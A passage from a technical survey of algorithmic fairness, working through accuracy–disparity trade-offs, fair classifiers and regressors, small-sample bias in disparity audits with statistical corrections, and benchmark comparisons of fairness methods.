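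With base rates of 0.80 in group A and 0.50 in group B, a lender that approves the same share of each group must have group error rates that sum to at least 0.30, even if it knows exactly who will repay. It could approve 65% of each group, for an error rate of 0.15 in both. It could also approve 80% of each, with no errors in group A and an error rate of 0.30 in group B. If group B makes up only 10% of applicants, the second policy is 97% accurate overall. Zhao and Gordon point out that overall error can be small even when the error rate for a minority group is large.

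The bound applies to the total error, not to the error that parity adds. The lender in the original example had error rates of 0.22 and 0.30, which already sum to 0.52, so the bound doesn't show whether equalizing its selection rates would reduce accuracy. The bound is most informative when prediction is nearly perfect and base rates differ widely.

Equal error rates don't rule out a perfect predictor, so *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) presents them as an alternative to demographic parity.

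*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) proves a similar lower bound for regressors when the averages or other moments of the outcome differ between groups. The earlier example illustrates the bound for averages, since equal mean predictions forced a $1,000 gap between the groups' mean signed errors. A group's root mean squared error is at least the absolute value of its mean signed error, so the two root mean squared errors must sum to at least $1,000.

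### The most accurate classifier within a disparity limit

How much accuracy does parity add to the bill of an imperfect classifier? Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derive the classifier with the fewest errors among all those that keep a gap within a chosen limit. They assume that the true chance of a positive outcome is known for everyone. A limit on the gap in selection rates replaces the usual threshold of 1/2 with two thresholds:

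threshold in A = 1/2 + t/(2r_A)

threshold in B = 1/2 − t/(2r_B)

Here A is the group with the higher selection rate, r_A and r_B are the groups' shares of the population, and t is the smallest number that brings the gap within the limit. (One summary formula in the paper omits the 2 before r_A and r_B, but the general theorem implies it.)

This form arises because the lender can close the gap from either side. Approving someone with a 0.45 chance of repaying, instead of refusing them, raises the expected number of errors by 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. Per unit of selection rate, lowering the threshold in group B therefore adds r_B × (1 − 2 × threshold) expected errors, and raising the threshold in group A adds r_A × (2 × threshold − 1). If these amounts differed, the lender could reach the same gap with fewer errors by relying more on the change that adds fewer. At the optimum, both equal t, so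 t is the extra error per unit of gap removed.

Suppose the chances of repaying are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in group A and between 0 and 0.8 in group B. With a threshold of 0.50 for everyone, the selection rates are 0.625 in group A and 0.375 in group B.

| Group sizes | Gap | Threshold in A | Threshold in B | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 28.75% | 28.75% | 28.75% |
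| Equal | 0.125 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 29.06% | 29.06% | 29.06% |
| Equal | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 30.00% | 30.00% | 30.00% |
| 80% A, 20% B | 0 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 28.95% | 31.95% | 29.55% |

For equal groups, removing the first half of the gap adds 0.31 percentage points of error, and removing the second half adds 0.94. The lender first changes its decisions about people close to the threshold, where either decision is almost equally likely to be wrong, and then has to change clearer ones. Zeng and colleagues prove that the curve of added error is convex for gaps in selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates, so each equal reduction in the gap adds at least as much error as the one before. In a companion paper, *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024), their method lost 0.5 points of accuracy on the Adult data when they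 tightened the limit on the gap in selection rates from 0.14 to 0.08, and 0.9 points when they tightened it from 0.06 to zero.

In the last row of the table, where group B is a small minority, its threshold moves four times as far as group A's, and its error rate rises by 3.2 points, compared with 0.2 points for group A. Minimizing overall error puts most of the additional errors in the smaller group, and in this example they are loans to people who will probably default.

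For equal opportunity, the thresholds are q_A/(2q_A − t) for group A and q_B/(2q_B + t) for group B. A is now the group with the higher true positive rate, and q is the share of the whole population that belongs to the given group and has a positive outcome.

These rules require each person's group as an input, but Zeng and colleagues also derive the best classifier that doesn't use it. For demographic parity, its threshold depends on the probability that a person belongs to group A, given their other characteristics. With groups of equal size and t = 0.1, someone whose probability is 90% faces a threshold of 0.58. A member of group B with the same characteristics faces the same threshold, even though the limit on disparity is meant to raise group B's selection rate.

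### Equalized odds and the overlap of ROC regions

Equalized odds can reduce utility even when base rates are the same. The loss depends on how well the scores separate positive from negative outcomes in each group. An *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) shows this separation by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. A lender can also reach points below the curve by choosing at random between thresholds, but it needs better scores to get above the curve.

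Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, which puts them at the same point on a ROC plot. Hardt and colleagues conclude that, to meet this requirement, a classifier built by adjusting existing scores must lie in the overlap of the regions under the groups' ROC curves. At each false positive rate, the best available point is on the lower of the two curves.

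Suppose that scores are normal with standard deviation 1, and that people who would repay score 2 points higher on average than people who would default in group A, but only 1 point higher in group B. At a false positive rate of 0.20, the highest possible true positive rate is 0.88 in group A and 0.56 in group B. Equalized odds requires equal rates in both groups, so at this false positive rate the lender can approve at most 56% of the people in group A who would repay. To lower group A's true positive rate to 0.56, the lender has to discard some of its information about group A, for example by choosing at random between a strict and a lenient threshold.

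Equal opportunity is less restrictive because each group can stay on its own ROC curve. If both groups had a true positive rate of 0.56, the false positive rate would be 0.20 in group B and 0.03 in group A.

If the curves cross, the limiting group changes with the false positive rate. Hardt and colleagues see the dependence on the worse-predicted group as an advantage, because a lender under equalized odds can improve its results only by predicting better for that group. This incentive works only if the lender can get better data or models. If the scores already make the best use of the available inputs, retraining on those inputs cannot raise the lower curve.

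### Approximate parity for regressors

Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, relax demographic parity for regressors by allowing the groups' distributions of predictions to differ by up to a tolerance e. They compare people at the same rank within their groups, such as the two medians, and measure the gap between their predictions. Their solutions for two groups depend on how the gaps at different ranks are combined:

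- *Soft-thresholding* applies when the tolerance limits the average absolute gap, which is the Wasserstein-1 distance. It reduces every gap by the same amount and sets smaller gaps to zero.
- *Shrinkage* applies when the tolerance limits the root mean square of the gaps. It multiplies all of them by the same factor.
- *Clipping* applies when the tolerance limits the largest gap. It cuts larger gaps down to e and leaves the rest alone.

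Suppose the groups are equally large and the gaps in the four quarters of the ranking, from lowest to highest predictions, are 1, 1, 2 and 4. Each method in the table halves its own measure of distance.

| | Original | Soft-thresholding | Shrinkage | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second quarter | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Third quarter | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Highest quarter | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
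| Added squared error | 0 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Soft-thresholding and clipping add the same error in this example but help different people. If only the highest quarter gets a loan, the gap among the people who matter for the decision is 3 after soft-thresholding and 2 after clipping.

When the gap is a constant d at every rank, the three methods coincide, and the added error has a simple formula. Let r₁ and r₂ be the groups' shares of the population. The best adjustment keeps the average of the two groups' predictions, weighted by r₁ and r₂, fixed at each rank, because changing this average would add error without reducing the gap.

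1. To reduce the gap from d to e, the predictions for group 1 move by r₂(d − e) and those for group 2 by r₁(d − e), in opposite directions.
2. If the original predictions were the true expected outcomes, the mean squared error rises by the square of each movement.
3. Weighting the increases by group size gives r₁r₂²(d − e)² + r₂r₁²(d − e)². Since r₁ + r₂ = 1, this simplifies to

added squared error = r₁r₂(d − e)²

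For groups of equal size and d = 2, the added error is 0.25 at e = 1 and 1.00 at e = 0. Closing the second half of the gap adds 0.75, three times as much as closing the first half, as in the classifier example. If the groups' shares are 90% and 10%, full parity adds only 0.36 overall. But the small group's predictions move by 1.8 and the large group's by 0.2, so the squared error rises by 3.24 in the small group and 0.04 in the large one.

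Wang, Zhang and Wong found this pattern in simulations. They generated 50 datasets of 2,000 people in two equal groups, trained random forests and applied the adjustments to new data. With shrinkage, setting the tolerance at half the original gap removed almost half of the gap on the new data, with about a quarter of the utility loss of full parity. In a simulation with three groups making up 20%, 30% and 50% of the population, the smallest group's predictions changed almost three times as much as the largest group's.

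The agreement was looser on census data, where the task was to predict the logarithm of income for white and non-white Californians. Closing about half the gap avoided 61% of the loss in R² (the share of variance explained) that came with full parity, while the formula for shrinkage predicts about 73%. Part of the shortfall arises because the method uses estimated ranks, which changes predictions slightly whenever an adjustment is active. Full parity lowered R² by only 0.008 from 0.582.

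### When lower disparity costs nothing

The losses in utility above arise when we take the available inputs and recorded outcomes as given. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) argue that the trade-off often reflects worse information about one group. They assume that the recorded outcomes are correct, unlike in the earlier example of biased records, but that the inputs are noisier measures of ability for the disadvantaged group.

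They measure the quality of the information by *Chernoff information*, which describes how well the inputs separate the people with positive outcomes from the rest. If P₀(x) and P₁(x) are the probabilities of input x among people with negative and positive outcomes, it is

C = −min over u of log Σ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u, with 0 < u < 1

For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, C is the squared distance between the means divided by 8. In the ROC example, this gives 0.5 for group A and 0.125 for group B. Dutta and colleagues prove that when C differs between groups, changing the best classifiers to equalize true positive rates worsens this measure of accuracy in at least one group. The measure is only a rough guide to actual error rates, because exp(−C) is just an upper bound on the lowest achievable error rate. In the example, the bound is 0.61 for group A and 0.88 for group B,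 but if half of each group would repay, the lowest achievable error rates are 0.16 and 0.31.

A developer could close the resulting gap of 0.15 by making random mistakes in group A until its error rate is also 0.31. With equally large groups, the overall error rate would rise from 0.23 to 0.31. If better inputs for group B separated its members as well as those of group A, both groups' error rates and the overall rate would be 0.16. The disparity is zero in both cases. Dutta and colleagues derive a condition under which collecting another input improves separation, which a developer can use to check whether the second approach is possible. They don't show that such inputs exist in any given application, or what collecting them would cost.

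Their main theorem states that for a classifier that satisfies equal opportunity but isn't the most accurate on the available data, there are "ideal" distributions on which it is both fair and as accurate as possible. They conclude that developers should measure accuracy against ideal data. However, the theorem shows only that such distributions exist. They may not describe the real population, so a lender that relied on them without further evidence could give loans to people who can't repay.

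### The frontier with limited data

A developer who has decided how to balance the groups' errors must still estimate the model from a sample. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study this problem for a linear model that must serve two groups, red and blue. Their definition of dominance is stricter than the one based on overall utility and disparity. One model dominates another only if its error is no higher in either group, the gap between the groups' errors is no larger, and at least one of these three figures is lower. For example, suppose two equally large groups have error rates of 0.10 and 0.30 under one model and 0.20 each under another. The second model dominates on overall error and disparity, but not under the stricter definition, because it raises one group's error from 0.10 to 0.20.

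The *frontier* consists of the models that no other model dominates. In what the paper calls the group-balanced case, each group has the lower error under the model that suits it best, and a developer can trace the whole frontier by minimizing

λ × error in the red group + (1 − λ) × error in the blue group

for every weight λ between 0 and 1. A higher λ gives more weight to the red group, which doesn't always mean less disparity. Moving λ towards the point of equal errors reduces the gap, but moving past that point increases it again.

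Fallah and colleagues show that a small estimation error can shift error from one group to the other while barely changing the weighted average of the two groups' errors. Suppose a model has one input and one coefficient, b, and the best value of b is 1 for the red group and 0 for the blue group. Beyond the unavoidable noise, the squared error is then (b − 1)² for the red group and b² for the blue group. With equal weights, the average is lowest at b = 0.5.

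| Estimated coefficient | Added error, red | Added error, blue | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.2025 | 0.3025 | 0.2525 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.1600 | 0.3600 | 0.2600 | 0.20 |

An estimate of 0.60 raises the average by only 0.01 but creates a gap of 0.20. If more data halves the estimation error, the excess in the average falls to a quarter of its size, but the gap falls only to half. The target minimizes the weighted average, so small movements away from it barely change the average, but they lower one group's error and raise the other's. For a simple class of models, Fallah and colleagues prove that with large samples, each group has roughly an even chance of a lower error than under the intended model.

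They also work out how to divide a fixed number of observations between the groups. If the developer already knows how the inputs vary and correlate within each group, the best ratio of red to blue observations is roughly

λσ_red / ((1 − λ)σ_blue)

multiplied by a factor for how much the inputs vary in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the outcomes. With equal weights and similar inputs, a group with twice the noise should therefore get twice the observations. If the developer must also estimate how the inputs vary, there is a further source of error that grows with the difference between the groups' best coefficients. For very different groups, the best samples are then closer to equal in size. Equal samples don't guarantee equal losses, however, because the same error in a shared coefficient matters more in a group whose inputs vary more.

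Across the whole frontier, the difference between the intended and achieved errors shrinks with the square roots of the sample sizes, so halving it takes about four times as much data. These results apply to linear models and two groups, and extend to logistic regression and related models. For classifiers with a limit on the gap in selection rates, Zeng and colleagues similarly find in their companion paper that estimating each group's threshold can add to the error when the limit is strict enough to require different thresholds.

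### Equal rates with unequal benefits

In *When fairness metrics fail*, Fadina and Schmidt (2024) compare groups by decision utility instead of predictive performance. They assign a benefit to each of the four combinations of decision and outcome, calculate the average benefit in each group and take the difference. They argue that a classifier can have almost equal probabilities across groups and still be extremely unfair in its benefits.

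The general version of this claim depends on allowing benefits of any size. Fadina and Schmidt prove that if certain probabilities differ at all between groups, some choice of benefits makes the difference in average benefit arbitrarily large. This is unsurprising, since multiplying all benefits by 1,000 also multiplies the difference by 1,000. Their more useful result is that if the relevant probabilities differ by at most ε and the relevant differences between benefits are at most K, the disadvantage is at most 3εK. With ε = 0.01 and K = $230,000, the disadvantage can't exceed $6,900 per person.

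Their college example has a larger gap in probabilities. A college admits 80% of applicants from each group, but 90% of admitted students in the standard group graduate, against 70% in the protected group. Graduating is worth $170,000, and every other result is worth nothing. The difference in average benefit per applicant is

0.80 × (0.90 − 0.70) × $170,000 = $27,200

Selection rates are equal, but precision differs by 0.20, so an analyst who reported both would notice the problem. Fadina and Schmidt also prove that equal selection rates and equal precision together rule out a disadvantage if everyone who is refused gets the same benefit. The example is therefore more an argument against relying on selection rates alone than against probabilities in general.

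The size of the disadvantage depends on the assumed benefits. If graduating is worth $20,000, the difference is $3,200. If students who drop out also have $60,000 of debt, it rises to $36,800. But when the selection rates are equal, the protected group does worse under any assumptions that make graduating better than dropping out. Higher admission rates can't fully compensate in the original example, because admitting everyone in the protected group would still leave a difference of $3,400.

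When selection rates differ, even which group benefits more can depend on the values assigned to the outcomes. In the earlier example with perfectly accurate scores, the lender approved 80 people in group D, of whom 66 would repay, and 40 people in group E, of whom 30 would repay. Suppose a borrower gains 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses c units from a default. The total benefit is 66 − 14c in group D and 30 − 10c in group E. Group D does better if c is below 9 and worse if c is above 9, although the lender approves its members twice as often.

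Errors in the calculation can also reverse the recommended policy. Fadina and Schmidt's mortgage example has an approval rate of 80% in both groups, and 95% of approved borrowers in the standard group repay, against 90% in the protected group. The assumed benefits are $310,000 for a repaid mortgage, $160,000 for a default and $190,000 for a refusal. The protected group's disadvantage is $6,000, and the paper proposes to remove it by lowering that group's approval rate to 60%. But this calculation keeps the share of applicants who get a mortgage and repay it at 72%, which is impossible if the lender approves only 60%. Under the paper's own assumptions, an approved member of the protected group gains $105,000 on average compared with a refusal:

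0.90 × $310,000 + 0.10 × $160,000 − $190,000 = $105,000

Lowering the approval rate to 60% would increase the protected group's disadvantage to $27,000. Equal benefits require raising the rate to about 86%. Fewer approvals would help the protected group only if a default cost the borrower more than $890,000, because the average approved borrower would then be worse off than someone who was refused.

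The benefits in these examples are also the same for everyone. Fadina and Schmidt describe them as common benchmarks and leave differences in wealth to future work. A debt of $60,000 may do more harm to a student from a poor family, so using the same values for everyone could understate the disadvantage of a poorer group.

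## How small samples inflate measured disparity

An auditor estimates a model's accuracy for a group from the members of that group in a test set. Chance makes each estimate higher or lower than the true accuracy, so two groups with the same true accuracy will rarely have the same measured accuracy. Any summary that ignores the direction of a gap counts these random differences as disparity.

### Why chance errors don't cancel

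Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, give an example with two groups of 500 and 2,000 people and a true rate of 0.5 in both. The rate could be the true positive rate, in which case these are people with positive outcomes. The measured gap has a standard error of

√(0.25/500 + 0.25/2000) = 0.025

Some test sets will show a gap of +2.5 percentage points and others a gap of −2.5 points. Over many test sets, the signed gaps average zero, but the absolute gaps average 1.99 points because taking the absolute value makes every negative gap positive.

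This inflation follows from *Jensen's inequality*, which states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. The absolute value and the maximum of several values are both convex. Sampling error has often raised the highest measured group accuracy and lowered the lowest, so on average the measured maximum disparity is too large and the measured worst-group utility is too low.

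The bias is greatest when the true gap is small compared with the noise. If the rate in the smaller group rises to 0.55, the bias drops to 0.04 points, because the measured gap rarely has the wrong sign. Because the bias depends on the true gap, it can distort comparisons between models. If the old model has no gap and an updated one has a gap of 5 points, the audit will on average show an increase of only 3.05 points, since it overstates the old model's gap by much more. Averaging ten such audits reduces the standard deviation to 32% of its original size, but the expected measured increase is still 3.05 points.

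### A hundred groups with the same accuracy

Lum and colleagues tested their six summaries of disparity (the maximum disparity, the max-min ratio, the largest deviation, the mean disparity, the variance and generalized entropy) in a simulation. They split 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups and spaced the groups' true performance evenly from a lower limit to 0.9. They drew each group's results at random, 1,000 times for each setting. All six summaries overstated the disparity on average, and the bias grew with the number of groups.

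In one of their later cases, 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 0.8. The sampling variance of each group's measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032. Because the true accuracies are identical, this is also the expected between-group variance. The standard deviation is √0.0032, or 0.057. A hundred draws from a normal distribution span about five standard deviations on average, so the expected maximum disparity is about 5 × 0.057 = 0.28, even though the model is equally accurate for every group.

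The same approximation shows what happens when an analyst divides 5,000 people more finely. The true disparity is zero in every row.

| Groups | People in each | Maximum disparity | Mean disparity | Total disparity | Between-group variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.06 | 0.014 | 0.14 | 0.0003 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.18 | 0.032 | 1.6 | 0.0016 |
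| 100 | 50 | 0.28 | 0.045 | 4.5 | 0.0032 |

Total disparity grows fastest because each group is noisier and there are more of them to add up. An analyst who compares 15 age groups with 40 language groups would therefore tend to find more disparity by language even if the true disparities were the same. Lum and colleagues caution that this pattern depends on the groups being equal in size, because a few very unequal groups can produce more bias than many equal ones.

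### Subtracting the noise

The bias of the variance has an exact formula. Let uₖ be the measured value for group k, μₖ its true value and σₖ² its sampling variance, and suppose the groups' errors are independent.

1. The sum of squared distances from the average is Σuₖ² − Kū².
2. The expected value of uₖ² is μₖ² + σₖ², and that of ū² is μ̄² + Σσₖ²/K².
3. The noise therefore adds Σσₖ² × (K − 1)/K to the sum. Lum and colleagues divide by K − 1 to get the variance, which gives

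expected measured variance = true variance + (1/K) × Σσₖ²

The *corrected variance* subtracts an estimate of the last term. For a proportion such as accuracy, the estimate of σₖ² is uₖ(1 − uₖ)/nₖ, where nₖ is the number of people in group k. With 100 groups of 50, the correction removes nearly all of the spurious 0.0032. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero. William Cochran introduced the correction in 1954, and researchers who combine the results of many studies still use it.

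The correction works badly for tiny groups. A group of one person has a measured accuracy of 0 or 1, so uₖ(1 − uₖ) is zero and the formula gives a sampling variance of zero. In the Adult census data, many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one person. On average, the formula understates the sampling variance by 10% in a group of 10 and by 2% in a group of 50.

### Why the bootstrap needs a second correction

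A corrected estimate still needs an interval around it. A common method is the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws people from the test set with replacement, recalculates the summary each time and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. The measured accuracies already contain one round of chance, and resampling adds another. For a group of n people with true accuracy μ, the variance of a resampled accuracy is

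2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

With 100 groups of 50, this is 0.0063, about twice the original sampling variance. Subtracting one round of noise leaves about 0.0032, so the interval centres on a disparity that doesn't exist. The *double-corrected variance* subtracts both rounds.

Over 1,000 repetitions, Lum and colleagues checked how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true variance. Group sizes ranged from 10 to 90 people when they were unequal, and performance ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 when it differed between groups.

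| Group sizes | True performance | Uncorrected | Corrected | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The uncorrected intervals usually missed the true disparity, even when it was very large. The double-corrected intervals were wider than necessary when there was no disparity, so their coverage exceeded 95%. This extra width makes them less likely to detect small real disparities.

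The correction changed the conclusion about true positive rates on the Adult data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier with an accuracy of 87.3% and measured its disparities across five racial groups and eight age groups. The smallest racial group made up 0.9% of the test set and the smallest age group 0.1%. The uncorrected intervals for the disparity in true positive rates excluded zero for both race and age, while the double-corrected intervals included it. A developer who relied on the uncorrected intervals might have given up accuracy to fix a gap that could be noise. The corrected intervals still don't show that the rates are equal, because a true positive rate is calculated only from the people in each group who earn over $50,000, and there may be very few of them.

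For absolute gaps, the choice of bootstrap interval also affects how reliable an audit's conclusions are. Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 simulated audits of whether updating a model had changed its gap in true positive rates, and computed two intervals from the same resamples in each. The *percentile* interval is the middle 95% of the resampled estimates, and the *basic* interval mirrors that range around the original estimate, so the two have the same width. Switching from percentile to basic intervals lowered coverage from 92.2% to 84.6%. The number of audits with a correct, definite conclusion rose from 78 to 376, and the number with a wrong one rose from 3 to 43. Of those 43 audits, 13 found a reduction in disparity that had not happened.

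### Leaving out or down-weighting small groups

The simplest remedy is a minimum group size. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) requires 100 records for selection rates, and at least 30 positive and 30 negative outcomes for error rates. Estimates that meet these minimums can still be noisy. In the paper's diabetes data, the true positive rate for one racial group comes from 31 hospital visits by 24 patients. If that rate were 0.5, a 95% interval would extend about 18 percentage points in each direction, even if all 31 visits were independent. Rerunning the models under different numerical settings changed 6 of the 17 pass-fail verdicts whose sampling interval contained the limit of 0.05, and none of the other 43.

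A minimum group size can exclude the people an audit is most concerned about. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, describe a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It includes 2,689 women, but only 620 of them are over 80, and only 6 of those 620 are Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of race, age and gender have fewer than 25 patients. Analysts often drop such groups or merge them into a category like "other", which can hide a serious problem in one of them. Lum and colleagues warn that removing small groups can further marginalize people who are already marginalized.

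Keeping every group can also leave some metrics undefined. In *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) count how often this happens. A group of 10 has 286 possible confusion matrices, and 11 of them contain no actual positives, so their true positive rate is undefined. Software that recorded such a rate as zero would create a large false gap between groups.

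The approach of Kearns and colleagues, mentioned earlier, weights each gap by the group's share of the population, so small groups stay in the audit but barely affect its result. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) object in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that this lowers the standard of fairness for small groups. If the tolerance for the weighted gap is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never fail the test, even if every prediction for it is wrong. The weighting also discourages data collection. If a group makes up 1% of the data and its accuracy is 0.70 below the overall accuracy, its weighted gap is 0.007 and the model passes. If the developer then collects enough data to raise the group's share to 2%, the weighted gap rises to 0.014 and the same model fails.

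### Borrowing information from other groups

Another approach estimates a small group's performance partly from similar groups. Herlihy and colleagues fit a regression to the performance measured in each group, with terms for each race, age band and gender, and for each combination of all three. A penalty controls how much the estimates may differ. With no penalty, the estimates equal the measured values, and with a very large one, they are the same for every group. The analyst chooses the penalty by testing how well the estimates predict held-out data.

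Herlihy and colleagues tested the regression on hospital records, treating 73,988 admissions as the truth and drawing repeated samples of 5,000 as test sets. Its estimates were much more accurate than ordinary group values, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower and still had close to the intended coverage. For false negative rates, however, the intervals remained so wide that the researchers drew no conclusion about whether the groups differed.

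The gain in accuracy is an average over groups, and an unusual group can lose out. One of the methods they compare, *empirical Bayes*, moves each group value towards the centre and keeps only a fraction

τ² / (τ² + σₖ²)

of its distance, where τ² is the estimated true variance between groups. Suppose the centre is 0.80, τ is 0.05 and the sampling variance is 0.16/nₖ. If a group's true accuracy is 0.50 and it has 400 people in the test set, the method keeps 86% of the distance and the average estimate is 0.54. If the group has 6 people, the method keeps 9% and the average estimate is 0.77. A gap of 30 points has almost disappeared. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of educational assessments, found the same weakness in simulations. Heavy borrowing improved the coverage of intervals for very small groups but increased the error of the estimates when the other groups were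 different.

### Tests for many groups

A statistical test checks whether chance could explain a gap. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's selection rate with that of everyone else. It uses a normal approximation when there are at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people on each side of the comparison, and a Bayesian method otherwise. On COMPAS and Adult, a fixed limit of 0.1 flagged gaps in small groups that could be noise and missed smaller but statistically clear gaps in large ones.

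Some groups are too small for any test to detect discrimination. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model rejects 90% of the population and every member of a group, the group needs at least 35 members for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

Testing many groups creates the opposite problem. With 100 groups of 50 and no true disparity, the largest gap among the 4,950 pairs will typically be 28 points. The standard error for a pair is 0.08, so an ordinary test of that gap gives a p-value of about 0.0004. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content moderation system, tests only the pair with the largest gap. That gap exceeded the audit's minimum of 5 points but was not significant. Correcting for the choice of pair would only have strengthened that conclusion, but a significant result would have been hard to trust without the correction.

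Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, offer two kinds of guarantee for audits of many groups. To certify that a model performs adequately, they calculate bounds that hold for all groups at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. To flag problems, they limit the share of flags expected to be false. They applied the second method to COMPAS records for 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age, flagging groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, with at most 10% of flags expected to be false.

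Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, also test against a tolerance instead of zero, so a trivial gap doesn't count as a violation just because the test set is huge. In their framework, a regulator who wants to prove a violation needs few false accusations, so the test declares a violation only if the lower confidence bound exceeds the tolerance. A developer looking for early signs of trouble may prefer a more sensitive test that produces more false alarms.

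The number of groups also affects how much data an audit needs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that reliably testing the maximum gap over many groups can require an infeasibly large sample. Their CVaR measure can use a test set whose size doesn't depend on the number of groups, if the auditor can choose how many people to sample from each. But its guarantee is weaker, because the audit may miss a few badly served groups.

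### Counting only the significant part of a gap

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns the test into a score called *significant excess*. A group's significant excess is the distance from zero to the nearer end of its confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. For example, a gap of 0.12 with an interval from 0.03 to 0.21 has a significant excess of 0.03, while a gap of 0.25 with an interval from −0.05 to 0.55 has a significant excess of zero. The average over all groups can be used to rank models.

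The paper also uses a similar threshold during training, so that training doesn't reduce utility just to remove noise. The clearest result comes from German Credit, where the 500 people in the training data are split into 32 groups of about 16. Almost none of the gaps in true positive rates were significant. Under a strong fairness penalty, the model's log loss (a penalty for confident wrong predictions) stayed near the 0.53 of ordinary training when the threshold was used, but rose to about 0.69 without it. A model that gives everyone a probability of 0.5 has the same log loss of about 0.69.

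However, as the paper acknowledges, a real disparity in a small group can also count as zero, and the training method then does little to reduce it. The score also creates a bad incentive, because testing on fewer people widens the intervals and tends to make a model look fairer. The intervals aren't adjusted for the number of groups either, so in an audit of 228 groups, like the paper's most finely divided version of Adult, about 11 could show an excess by chance. Readers need the group sizes and intervals alongside the score to tell whether a good score reflects a fair model or too little data.

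Himmelreich and colleagues address the incentive by reversing the burden of proof. Their "optimist" presumes that a model is good enough for a group until the data show otherwise, and their "pessimist" presumes the reverse. For a group with measured accuracy u, the two report the upper and lower ends of

u ± 1.64 × √(u(1 − u)/n)

and each then takes the lowest figure over all groups. If 50 people have a measured accuracy of 0.80, the optimist credits the model with 0.89 and the pessimist with 0.71. With 1,000 people, the figures are 0.82 and 0.78. Under the pessimist's rule, a developer can usually improve the score by collecting more data on small groups. The formula needs a better estimate of uncertainty for tiny groups, since a single correct prediction would give an accuracy of 1 with no margin of error.

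When a group is small, it can also be better to collect more data than to judge the model. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) gives a rule for choosing between fixing the model, collecting data, monitoring and doing nothing. The rule considers the size of the gap, the probability that it exceeds a limit, the width of its interval and the number of relevant people in the group. In simulations, it reduced the average decision loss by 19.2% compared with acting on the gap alone, with fewer false alarms and fewer missed disparities. That reduction depends on the loss assigned to each mistake, which would differ between a hospital and a music service. The diabetes data include only six Hispanic women over 80, so such a rule would probably recommend collecting more data, which none of the statistical corrections can replace.

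## Benchmark experiments that report disparity and utility together

A benchmark experiment trains several models on a public dataset and measures their utility and disparity on records not used in training. Such experiments can show how much a method reduces disparity and utility on real data. Both amounts depend heavily on what the experimenter compares the method with.

### Low disparity from a nearly uniform predictor

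In their 2024 experiments with VFair, the training method that reduces the spread of individual losses, Wang and colleagues report utility, worst-group utility and disparity side by side. On one of their datasets, Law School, the models predict a result on the bar exam that US lawyers must pass, coded as 0 or 1. The groups are based on sex and race. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

| | Mean squared error | Worst group's error | Maximum disparity | Total disparity |
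|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.129 | 0.198 | 0.073 | 0.135 |
| DRO | 0.249 | 0.250 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| VFair | 0.130 | 0.191 | 0.066 | 0.125 |

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) gives extra weight to people with large losses, on the assumption that many of them belong to a badly served group. It needs an estimate of how small that group is, and Wang and colleagues supplied the true share. On the Law School dataset, DRO had by far the lowest disparity, 98% below that of ordinary training. But it did this by predicting close to 0.5 for everyone, and the error of the worst-served group, which DRO is meant to help, rose from 0.198 to 0.250.

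VFair reduced the maximum disparity by only 10%, but it also lowered the worst group's error and raised the overall error by less than 0.001. Someone who ranked the three models by disparity alone would put DRO first. Reporting either the overall error or the worst group's error alongside disparity is enough to show that this ranking is misleading.

VFair's trade-off looks better on COMPAS, where it cut the maximum disparity from 0.025 to 0.009 and barely changed the overall error, from 0.231 to 0.232. But the error under ordinary training was already close to the 0.25 of a uniform predictor, so VFair could move its predictions towards 0.5 with little increase in error. The very small spread of its losses suggests that it moved them this way.

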